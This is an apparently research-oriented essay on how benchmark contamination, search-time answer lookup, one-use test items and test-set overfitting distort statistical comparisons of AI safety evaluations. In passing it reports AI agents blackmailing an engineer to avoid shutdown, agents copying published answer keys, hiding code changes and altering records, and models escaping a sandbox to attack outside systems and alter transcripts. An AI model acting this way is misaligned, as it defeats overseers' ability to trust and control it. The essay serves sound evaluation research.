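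Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that whether prior access to test items matters depends on what the score is supposed to show. Prior access becomes contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability. Training B on 60 of the 300 prompts doesn't undermine a claim that it refuses those 300, but an evaluator who claims that B refuses harmful requests in general has to know how it responds to requests it hasn't practised.

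Kutasov and colleagues used tests in which an AI agent in a fictional company has a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The share of tests in which the model misbehaved fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the share fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of this data.

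However, this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated assessment that did not resemble the training scenarios. The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. This matched the improvement on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the separate assessment. An evaluator who had only the original tests would see the two kinds of training as equally good.

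Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. The blackmail test can't be used to detect this difference because Sonnet 4.5's score is already close to the best possible. After Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, a later post on its Alignment Science Blog described agents in newly built simulations altering records and hiding a code change.

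Exposure could also make a model look less safe. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If such stories can lower the rate, published transcripts of AIs that blackmail people might raise it. The researchers did not test this, so an evaluator who knows that a model has read about a test still can't tell whether that raised or lowered its score.

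### What pairing does with exposure

Now suppose that A and B would be equally safe on new prompts, but B complies 15 percentage points less often on the 60 prompts it has seen. (This requires that B would otherwise have complied with at least 15% of them, which is plausible if they are well-known jailbreaks.) B's compliance rate on the whole test falls by 20% of 15, or 3 points, so A seems less safe. The next table uses the standard errors from the 300-prompt example.

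| | Separate sets of 300 prompts | The same 300 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False difference | 3 points | 3 points |
| Standard error | 2.44 points | 1.47 points |
| z | 1.23 | 2.04 |
| Chance of a significant result | 23% | 53% |

Pairing doesn't change the false difference, but it makes the evaluator more certain of it. In the paired study, the evaluator would find a significant difference between two equally safe systems about half the time, instead of the 5% the significance test should allow. More prompts make this worse. With 3,000 prompts, of which B had seen 600, the paired z would be about 6.5.

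The bias is the share of items that A has seen times the resulting change in A's score on those items, minus the same product for B. If both systems have seen the same 60 prompts, and this lowers both compliance rates on them by 15 percentage points, the two products cancel and the bias is zero. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a tool that detects prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads), relies on this idea when it argues that the public test sets are almost certainly in the training data of every modern detector, so contamination is "a property of the field" and not of any one system.

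That argument accounts for exposure but not for its effect, which can differ between systems. One developer may have left a public test set in a large body of web training text, while another used it repeatedly in safety training. If exposure lowers A's compliance on the seen prompts by 5 points and B's by 15, a false difference of 2 points remains even though both have seen the same prompts.

Equal exposure can also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose A complies 4 percentage points more often than B on new prompts of every kind, but both have learned to refuse the 60 public prompts in a set of 300. Those 60 prompts then produce no discordant items, and the measured gap shrinks to 80% of 4 points, or 3.2 points.

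Comparisons between versions of one model are safer in this respect, because the versions share most of their training. Wang uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same saved model, so both runs inherited anything that model had memorised. Averaging the scores over five successive checkpoints raised the paired z from 1.7 to 3.5. But if one run had later trained on text containing the test problems, averaging would also make the resulting false difference look more significant.

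If the evaluator knows which prompts B has seen, they can remove the 3-point bias by leaving those prompts out for both systems. Using only the remaining 240 prompts raises the standard error slightly, from 1.47 points to about 1.64. However, evaluators seldom have a list of the prompts a system has seen.

### When scores fall on new prompts

An evaluator who has no list of the items a system has seen can write new prompts and check whether the scores fall. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety classifiers, which are models that screen requests before a chat model answers them. Each classifier labelled 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer on the public prompts, labelled 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

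Part of the fall in the published figures comes from the mix of prompts rather than exposure. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, and a classifier that lets almost everything through does well on harmless prompts. The last two columns below give the share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught, calculated from Young's totals. They are ranges because the totals don't determine how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each classifier got right.

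| Classifier | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both the public and the new prompts. The falls for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real, and they change the ranking. Qwen3Guard beat Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B by 35 points on the public prompts but lost to it by 16 on the new ones. Someone who ran a paired comparison on only the public prompts would have chosen Qwen3Guard with great confidence.

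This still doesn't prove contamination, because Qwen3Guard may be bad at recognising disguised requests. Many of the new prompts hide the request in a professional setting, for example by claiming to work for a supplier who needs access to a database, while many public ones ask for something harmful outright. Young acknowledges that this difference in style could explain the gap. Testing new prompts written as bluntly as the public ones, or public requests rewritten in a professional setting, would help separate the two explanations.

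Evaluators can also use dates to find items that a system can't have seen. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed before or after a model's training cutoff, in two-month intervals, and compares the scores. The method suits factual questions better than refusals, because a request for bomb instructions isn't tied to a date. Evaluators can still sort harmful prompts by first publication date, but newer jailbreaks may also be more sophisticated than older ones.

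### Answers found during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three Perplexity search agents on three public tests of knowledge and reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, each agent found a copy of the test on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. In some cases, an agent's log showed that it had replaced its own answer with the published one.

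Comparing accuracy on the questions where agents found the test on Hugging Face with accuracy on the rest would be unreliable, since the questions differ. The researchers therefore used a paired design and reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the unpaired comparison had shown no benefit from finding the test, but the rerun showed a benefit for the most thorough of the three agents.

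Because so few questions are affected, the total score changes by roughly half a point or less. That could still matter when comparing systems with nearly equal scores, especially because their exposure may differ greatly. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's previews. Blocking one site also left other copies accessible.

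In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for answers anywhere on the web. They gave three commercial agents the same 100 questions from the medical test MedQA.

| Agent | Questions found with their answers | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
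| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | – |

Gemini found the answers to 51 more questions than Step, but this hardly affected the comparison. Gemini led by 6 points with search and 5 points without. It could already answer most of the questions without search, so finding the answers could raise its score very little. The size of the bias depends on both how many items each system has seen and how much seeing them changes its score.

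Valyu's clean record comes from its choice of sources. It appears to search curated collections such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. When the researchers gave it questions made from PubMed articles, it found the answers to 78% of them. An agent that is the least exposed on one test can therefore be heavily exposed on another.

Exposure mattered more on MedMCQA, another collection of medical exam questions. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, found the answers to 24% of the questions while searching and got about 95% of those questions right. Without search, it scored 72.5% on the whole set. If it would also have scored 72.5% without search on the questions whose answers it found, copied answers account for about 5 of the 15 points that search added.

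Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on those for which its searches found no sign of a benchmark (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only 3 of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may exist because the questions for which it did find signs of a benchmark were easier, so a rerun with the sources blocked would give a better estimate.

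A refusal test has no answer to copy, but a search can reveal that the request comes from a test. An agent that looks up a harmful request and finds it in a list of test prompts can infer that it is probably being evaluated, much as it could if the prompt included a notice to that effect. On MedXpertQA, Tongyi's searches returned a page from a dataset host, an exam site or a similar source for about 41% of the questions. This figure may overstate the problem, because some of these pages may have had nothing to do with the benchmark.

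The test environment itself can also contain the answer. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a programming task whose project history includes the later correction. They argue that evaluators have to record this contamination for each run, since the answer to the same item may be exposed in only some runs. The record should come from the agent's search queries, opened pages and file accesses. Instructing the system not to look for answers isn't enough, because it may not comply.

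Isolating the agent from the internet prevents most of this, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked outside systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that they did, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. The investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered, so evaluators of highly capable agents need monitoring that the agents can't change.

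### Prompt pairs with one familiar version

Contamination causes a separate problem for prompt pairs. Evaluators often make a pair by editing a published prompt, so the system may have seen one version but not the other. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the published prompts and 80% of the edited ones. If it would have refused only 80% of the published prompts had they been new, the 10-point difference comes entirely from familiarity, not from what the edit changed.

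This problem occurs even when the evaluator tests only one system. It is particularly likely in comparisons between languages, where the published prompts are usually in English and the evaluator has them translated. The system may then look less safe in the other language partly because it was trained on the English prompts.

The cleanest remedy is to reword the published item without changing the underlying request, then create the second version from the new text, so that both versions are new. Giving the system the published wording as a third version lets the evaluator estimate how much familiarity contributes, though that estimate also includes any effect of the rewording. The paraphrase baseline for gender swaps on MedQA has a similar advantage, because the gender-swapped and paraphrased questions are both new. Familiarity with the original question should therefore affect the comparison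 of each with the original about equally.

The other remedy is to cross familiarity with the condition. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model recommends a specialist more often for men than for women. Half of the published cases describe a man and half a woman, and the evaluator writes the opposite version of each. Let m be the true difference between men and women, and f the amount that familiarity adds to the score of the published version.

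| Published version | Man's score minus woman's score | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describes a man | m + f | 7 points |
| Describes a woman | m − f | −3 points |

The average of the two rows is m, here 2 points, and half the difference between them is f, here 5 points. Averaging cancels the effect of familiarity, just as averaging over both orders cancels a position effect when a judge compares two answers. An evaluator who used only the published cases about men would have reported a bias of 7 points. The method assumes that familiarity adds the same amount for men and women, and that the true difference is the same in both sets of cases.

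Familiarity can matter even when it is equal in the two halves of a pair. Burnat and Davidson used the same request whether the introduction called it a safety test or live use, so familiarity with the request could not create a difference on its own, but it could change the size of one. A model might react to the word "evaluation" only when the request is also familiar, or it might refuse a well-known request so reliably that the introduction has no effect.

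They planned to check this by giving every request a familiarity score before testing. If the framing effect came only from recognised requests, it should shrink towards zero among the least familiar ones. They had not settled on a scoring method and left the analysis for the larger study, so their pilot results can't rule out recognition as the explanation. The pilot also had only 20 requests, so dividing them by familiarity would have left very few in each group.

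### Checking for exposure

The most direct check is to search the training data for the items. Developers of commercial systems rarely publish that data, so outsiders have to search the web instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this with a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found signs of contamination in 1% to 47% of items, depending on the test. Systems generally scored higher on contaminated items in two of the six tests, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. A match shows that a system could have seen an item, but this is not enough to estimate the bias.

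A search that finds no copy of an item is also weak evidence that the system hasn't seen it, because the developer may have used private data or the item may have appeared in other words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies from the training data can leave paraphrases, discussions of the solution and synthetic data made from the original. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on a test after training on rephrased test items that ordinary overlap checks missed.

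A second group of methods tests the model for signs that it has already seen an item. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) gives the model the first part of a test item and asks it to write the rest. A continuation that closely matches the original suggests that the model has seen the item, and the study found such evidence for GPT-4 on several public tests. Other methods measure perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Low perplexity may be a sign that the model has memorized the text.

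Asking a model to continue a text and measuring its perplexity are both awkward to use on harmful prompts. A model with safety training may refuse to continue a request for malware whether or not it remembers the text. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities, and a short, ordinary sentence such as "How do I pick a lock?" has low perplexity even for a model that has never seen it in a test. Burnat and Davidson accept that no practical method can certify that a model hasn't seen an item, and treat their planned score as a rough indicator.

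A contaminated model can seem normal everywhere except on the test, so checking for other changes in its behavior doesn't help either. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) deliberately trained models on test items and found that their perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed. Experiments like this are useful because the researchers know exactly which items each model has seen. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trains models from scratch with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test in the training data. A similar experiment on refusals could vary the number of copies of a safety test, then measure compliance with those prompts and with new ones.

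An evaluator can test a search agent without its tools to see how much it still gets right. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that, without internet access, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a test of searching for hard-to-find information. The model may have memorised the tasks or already known the facts, but either way it didn't need to search to solve nearly half of them.

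Detectors that read an agent's transcript make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label whether a page revealed the answer, and checked its labels against human ones. On one test, every case it flagged was genuine, but it missed one in six of the genuine cases. If an evaluator removes the flagged items, some contaminated ones will remain, and more of them will belong to the system that searches more.

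### What private items protect against

Keeping the items secret is the most common precaution. Angulo and colleagues argue that it prevents only the first of five problems, which is that the items themselves get into the training data. Second, the source material may still be public, so a private medical test written from published case reports can reward a model for remembering the reports. Third, a question may ask a model to predict an outcome from earlier evidence when the model has already learned the outcome. Fourth, a new item may follow a familiar pattern. Fifth, a system may find the answer during the test.

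The familiar pattern is probably the most relevant of these for safety. Many private jailbreak prompts follow public templates, such as asking the model to play a character without rules. A system trained on thousands of such prompts may refuse the private ones but comply with the same request in an unfamiliar form. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a set of changes that preserve what is being tested, such as new names or added irrelevant details, and reporting scores with and without them. A drop larger than chance would produce is evidence of this problem, though not proof.

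A private test has to be new to every system in the comparison. If A's developer wrote the test and used it to guide A's training, keeping it secret from B's developer makes the exposure less equal. Using a test from an independent evaluator avoids this at first, but sending the prompts to a commercial system also puts them on its developer's computers, and they may enter later training data unless an agreement prevents it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are sensible or the scores are right.

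Few evaluators report enough for a reader to judge these risks. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents about AI evaluations and found none that addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed, so the more detailed counts are uncertain. Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a statement about each route, even if that statement is "unknown". A comparison needs these statements for both systems, because a 3-point lead means little if one system is known to be unexposed and the other is marked "unknown".

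## Items that can be used only once

A typed request can be reused because sending it to one system doesn't change what the other receives. Some of the most realistic safety tests rely on one-use items, whose first use changes or spoils any later use. Two systems can't both be tested on such an item in its original state, so the evaluator loses some or all of the precision that comes from pairing.

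### How items get used up

Jailbreaks lose their value as test items when developers defend against them. Suppose a researcher finds a new jailbreak, tests it on A and reports it to A's developer, who blocks it. Other developers read the report and block it too. If B comes out six months later and refuses the same prompt, the refusal may mean only that B's developer fixed a known weakness.

A live environment changes when a system acts in it. An evaluator can restore a simulation from a saved copy, but cannot do the same for a real inbox or a person who has already read an agent's message.

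Fictional scenarios can stop working once someone publishes them. A test that gives an agent the chance to blackmail an engineer is much less informative if the agent recognises the story. Publication can spoil the test for systems trained afterwards, but it still works for systems whose training ended before publication, provided they can't search the web.

People remember solutions, which matters when evaluators measure uplift, the extent to which a model helps people do something dangerous that they couldn't do alone. A participant who has completed a task with a model's help can't then attempt it unaided as if for the first time.

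### A laboratory trial with separate groups

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Each person stayed in one group throughout, which makes this a parallel-group trial.

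A crossover with four weeks in each condition would have failed for three reasons. The trial admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience, and most participants would probably no longer have qualified after four weeks in the laboratory. Someone who had learned to grow cells with a model's help would still know how after losing access to it, and a washout period would not remove that skill. The second group to use the models would also have had newer ones, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in the last weeks of the trial.

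Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.059). The researchers had planned for core completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Given the low rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, so it can't rule out a substantial effect. The models used in the trial date from mid-2025.

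### The cost of splitting the items

Suppose an evaluator has N items, each system's scores have variance σ², and the two systems' scores have correlation ρ. If both systems could take every item, the average difference between their scores would have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N.

When each item can serve only one system, each system gets N/2 items. The variance of each system's average is σ² divided by N/2, or 2σ²/N. The two averages are independent, so their variances add up to 4σ²/N. Dividing this by the paired variance gives the cost of splitting:

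4σ²/N ÷ 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N = 2/(1 − ρ)

The 2 comes from halving the number of items per system, and the 1 − ρ from losing the covariance.

| Correlation ρ | Increase in variance | One-use items needed to match 300 shared items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 times | 600 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 times | 857 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 times | 2,000 |

In the 300-prompt example, giving each system a different 150 prompts raises the standard error of the 4-point gap from 1.47 points to 3.46. The z-statistic falls from 2.72 to 1.16, and the chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points falls from about 78% to 21%.

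When N one-use items are divided equally among k systems, each system gets N/k items. Comparing any two systems with the same precision then takes k/(1 − ρ) times as many items as a shared set would, where ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same items. Six systems with a correlation of 0.5 would need 12 times as many one-use items as shared ones.

The same formula applies to people. In the cell culture task, the standard error of the difference between the groups was about 7.8 percentage points. If all 153 participants could have attempted the task as novices in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, the standard error would have been about 3.9 points.

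### Matched items

An evaluator can recover part of the loss by using matched items, which are two items designed to be similar in content and difficulty. For example, an agent might discover the engineer's secret in an email in one version of the blackmail scenario and in a calendar entry in the other. The evaluator randomly assigns one version to each system, then subtracts one score from the other as if both systems had taken the same item.

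N items make N/2 matched pairs. Let τ (tau) be the share of the covariance that the match keeps, so τ is 1 if the two items are as good as identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The difference within a pair has variance 2σ²(1 − τρ), and averaging over N/2 pairs gives:

4σ²(1 − τρ)/N

The next table applies this to the 300-prompt example, using the two systems' actual variances.

| Design | Standard error of the gap |
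| --- | --- |
| Random split, no matching (τ = 0) | 3.46 points |
| Matched items, τ = 0.5 | 2.85 points |
| Matched items, τ = 0.8 | 2.42 points |
| Matched items, τ = 1 | 2.08 points |
| Same items for both systems | 1.47 points |

Even perfect matching leaves twice the variance of a same-item comparison, because there are only half as many pairs.

Because of the coin toss, poor matches make the comparison less precise but do not bias it. Without it, an evaluator who wrote the second versions later, when they had more practice, might give B harder items throughout. To estimate τ, the evaluator can give both systems both versions of some items that no longer need to stay secret, then divide the covariance of the systems' scores on different versions by the covariance of their scores on the same version.

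Matching can work for people too. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in the internet group with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Pairing people with similar scores and randomly assigning one person in each pair to use the models could have made the comparison somewhat more precise.

If close matches are hard to write, the evaluator can use a stratified random split, sorting the items into broad groups and dividing each group at random between the systems. This method relies on the groups capturing much of what makes items easy or hard. Suppose 100 of the 300 prompts are disguised requests and 200 are blunt ones. A complies with 30% of the disguised requests and 3% of the blunt ones, and B with 20% and 2%, for the usual overall rates of 12% and 8%. A purely random split could easily give one system 55 disguised requests and the other 45.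 Giving each system exactly 50 prevents this, but lowers the standard error only from 3.46 points to about 3.2, because most of the variation is within the two groups.

### Anchor items and reference systems

When pupils take different versions of a school exam, a few shared questions, called anchor items, can help examiners put the scores on one scale. The calculation uses an item response model, which estimates a number for each test-taker and each item. In a safety evaluation, the test-takers are AI systems and the items are requests. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds that a system complies with a request equal the system's tendency to comply minus the request's resistance.

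Anchor items alone do not make one-use items informative about the difference between two systems. Suppose A and B each take 100 one-use items of their own and 50 reusable anchor items. If only A has answered an item, a refusal fits the Rasch model equally well whether the item tends to draw refusals or A is cautious. The estimated difference between A and B therefore depends only on the 50 anchor items, unless the evaluator knows something else about the one-use items, such as that they were assigned at random.

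The one-use items become useful when a third system has also answered them. The evaluator's saved copy of an open model works well as a reference, because no developer can patch it. Suppose A complied with 30% of last year's attacks and the reference model with 50%. This year, B complied with 20% of a new set and the reference model with 40%. A is 0.85 below the reference in log-odds, and B is 0.98 below. B would therefore have complied with about 27% of last year's attacks, so only 3 of the 10 points between A and B reflect a difference in safety. With 100 attacks in each set, the standard error of the 0.13 difference in log-odds could be as large as 0.44, so even those 3 points are very uncertain.

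*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models in this linking role and notes that models, unlike people, don't tire or improve with practice. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running the same systems on the old and new versions of a benchmark whenever it changes, with paired tasks where possible.

These calculations assume that items have roughly the same order of difficulty for every system. A patch breaks this assumption by making an attack much harder on one system while leaving it unchanged on another. Items can also suit some developers' models better than others. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) selects questions that show little of this effect. For each model, it bases the selection only on answers from other developers' models. An evaluator could choose anchor items the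 same way.

Wang doubts that item response models work well for language models, and cites two earlier studies in which they didn't. When a model's answers vary from run to run, a few answers aren't enough to show how hard a question is. For example, if five reference systems each comply with a request 30% of the time and each is asked once, all five will refuse 17% of the time, and the request will seem much less likely to get compliance than it is. Collecting many answers from each reference system reduces this problem.

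*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) sets its scale with a panel of reference models and keeps an item only if at least one of them succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time. The scale can be imprecise for a system far outside the panel's range, so the method generates new items near that system's limit and places them on the same scale. A very cautious system would probably need new items because it would refuse nearly all the original ones.

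### Testing every system before disclosure

An evaluator can keep the full benefit of pairing by giving a new item to every system at about the same time, before disclosing it. For example, a researcher who finds a new jailbreak can send it to six systems that day before reporting it. No developer has had a chance to respond to it, so the ordinary paired formula applies. This works for attacks, unpublished scenarios and simulations that the evaluator can copy, but not for a task that involves one real person.

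Researchers should run an attack on all the systems at close to the same time, because the prompts pass through the developers' computers and a developer that monitors for attacks might block it within hours. This excludes systems that don't exist yet, and holding the attack back to test them later would leave current users exposed to a weakness that developers could have fixed.

The researcher also shouldn't select the attacks by how A responds to them. If they adjust prompts until 40 succeed against A, B will look safer on those 40 even if the same effort would have produced 40 successful attacks on B. The researcher can avoid most of this bias by developing the attacks on a third system, or by spending equal effort on A and B and testing both systems on all the resulting attacks.

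Evaluators should also store the answers, because they can be regraded after the item itself has become useless. Suppose A complied with 12% of last year's items and B with 13% of a matched set this year, but a new grader scored B. If the new grader regrades A's stored answers and gets 15%, B looks 2 points better than A instead of 1 point worse.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade essays, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in the study. The researchers also lost access to one model version partway through, so evaluators can't always return to the old grader. Regrading works only if the stored record contains everything the grader needs, including an agent's actions and tool results. It can't show how a new system would have responded.

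### Overfitting a test without seeing it

A fixed test also becomes less reliable when a developer uses its scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose B's developer trains 20 versions, has an evaluator test each one on 300 secret prompts, and releases the version with the lowest harmful compliance rate. If all 20 versions comply with 8% of harmful prompts in general, their scores will still differ by chance. If those errors are independent, the lowest score will be about 5%.

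The released version has overfitted the test, meaning it scores better than it would on new prompts, even though neither the model nor its developer has seen any of the items. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that hiding the test doesn't prevent this, because the choice of model still depends on the test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the problem the winner's curse. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning a model's settings on the test set is common.

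*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on live conversations instead of fixed items. Some companies could test several private versions and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was within the margins of error of about 20 points, but four other models ranked between the copies, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

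Pairing doesn't correct the bias from choosing a version by its score on the same items used for the final comparison. If A's developer submits one version and B's developer submits 20, B gets a false lead even when both final systems answer identical prompts. The simplest remedy is to choose the version on one set of items and make the final comparison on another. Splitting 300 prompts equally between the two sets raises the standard error of the paired comparison from 1.47 points to 2.08.

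Overfitting can be much worse when the developer uses each result to decide what to try next. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n items, the largest error is on the order of √(log k / n). If the developer combines models according to their earlier scores, the error can reach √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 50,000 items, these errors are about 1 and 14 percentage points, ignoring constants.

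### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They gave random labels to 20,000 examples, each described by 10,000 random numbers, and split them evenly between a training set and a holdout set reserved for testing. They selected the 500 variables that correlated best with the labels in the training set, from among those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set. A classifier built from these variables scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

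They then proposed a way to reuse a holdout set safely, called Thresholdout. Applied to a safety test, it would give the developer a practice set to use freely, while the evaluator keeps the holdout set secret and answers questions about it as follows:

1. The developer submits a version of the model, and the evaluator computes its score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the evaluator reports the practice score. Random noise in the threshold makes the exact cut-off unpredictable.
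3. If they differ by more, the evaluator reports the holdout score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

Suppose one version complies with 8% of the practice prompts and 9% of the holdout prompts. The developer usually receives 8% as the answer and learns only that the two scores are close. If another version scores 3% and 9%, the developer receives something like 9.3% and uses up part of the budget. The developer therefore learns little about the holdout set except when a version has overfitted the practice set.

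Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels, but its mathematical guarantee requires a very large holdout set. If an evaluator wants 100 answers to all be within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability, and allows a budget of one, the constants in the proof require about 1.4 million holdout items. In the experiment, Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires and a holdout set of 10,000 items, which is still far larger than most safety tests.

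They also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, and the evaluator says only whether each one is a significant improvement. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of answers, and each could lead the developer to a different 21st version. If the evaluator stops after a second yes, at most 211 sequences are possible. Testing the 21st version at a threshold of 0.05/211, or about 0.0002, then keeps the chance of falsely finding an improvement below 5%, however the developer used the earlier answers. However, an exact McNemar test needs at least 14 discordant items to pass this threshold, even when all of them are in the same direction.

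Other methods also limit the feedback. The Ladder, a method for running leaderboards, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* extends this approach to leaderboards with several criteria, which could include harmful compliance and over-refusal. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test the changes on the same benchmark. Its method gives the agent only a decision on each change and divides the allowed error among all possible sequences of decisions.

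### Why similar versions overfit less

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why overfitting is often milder than the worst case. A set of test items that happens to be easy for one model is probably also easy for a similar one. Their scores then rise together, so choosing the best of them adds little overfitting.

"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. At the classifiers' average error rate of 24.4%, this implies a correlation of about 0.59. By the standard calculation, a developer could test about 257,000 models on the 50,000 test images and have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 percentage point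 of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold.

The correlation that makes paired comparisons precise therefore also slows overfitting. In the example of 20 versions, each with a true compliance rate of 8%, the expected lowest score is about 5.1% if the versions' scores are uncorrelated, 6.3% if the correlation is 0.65, and 7.1% if it is 0.9.

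This is only partly reassuring for safety tests. Mania and colleagues studied image classifiers and left open whether other kinds of models are as similar to one another. Versions of a chat model that differ in their safety training may fail on quite different requests. Chance errors are also much larger with a few hundred prompts than with 50,000 images.

### Replacing old items with new ones

New test sets are the most direct check for overfitting. Mania and colleagues describe a study by Recht and others, who followed the original procedures to build new versions of ImageNet and another image test. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones too. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) takes this consistency as a sign that overfitting was not the main cause of the fall. If the same held for safety tests, a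 comparison between two systems would stay more reliable after repeated use than either system's score. However, developers may well train a chat model on known attacks, whereas they rarely train image classifiers on the test images.

An evaluator can renew a test gradually by replacing part of it each time. Suppose 200 of the 300 prompts are old and 100 are new, and B leads A by 6 points on the old prompts but by only 1 on the new ones. The drop might come from overfitting, contamination or chance. At the running example's rate of disagreement, the 5-point drop has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it isn't significant. The evaluator would need about 450 prompts in total, in the same proportions, for a 5-point drop to just reach significance.
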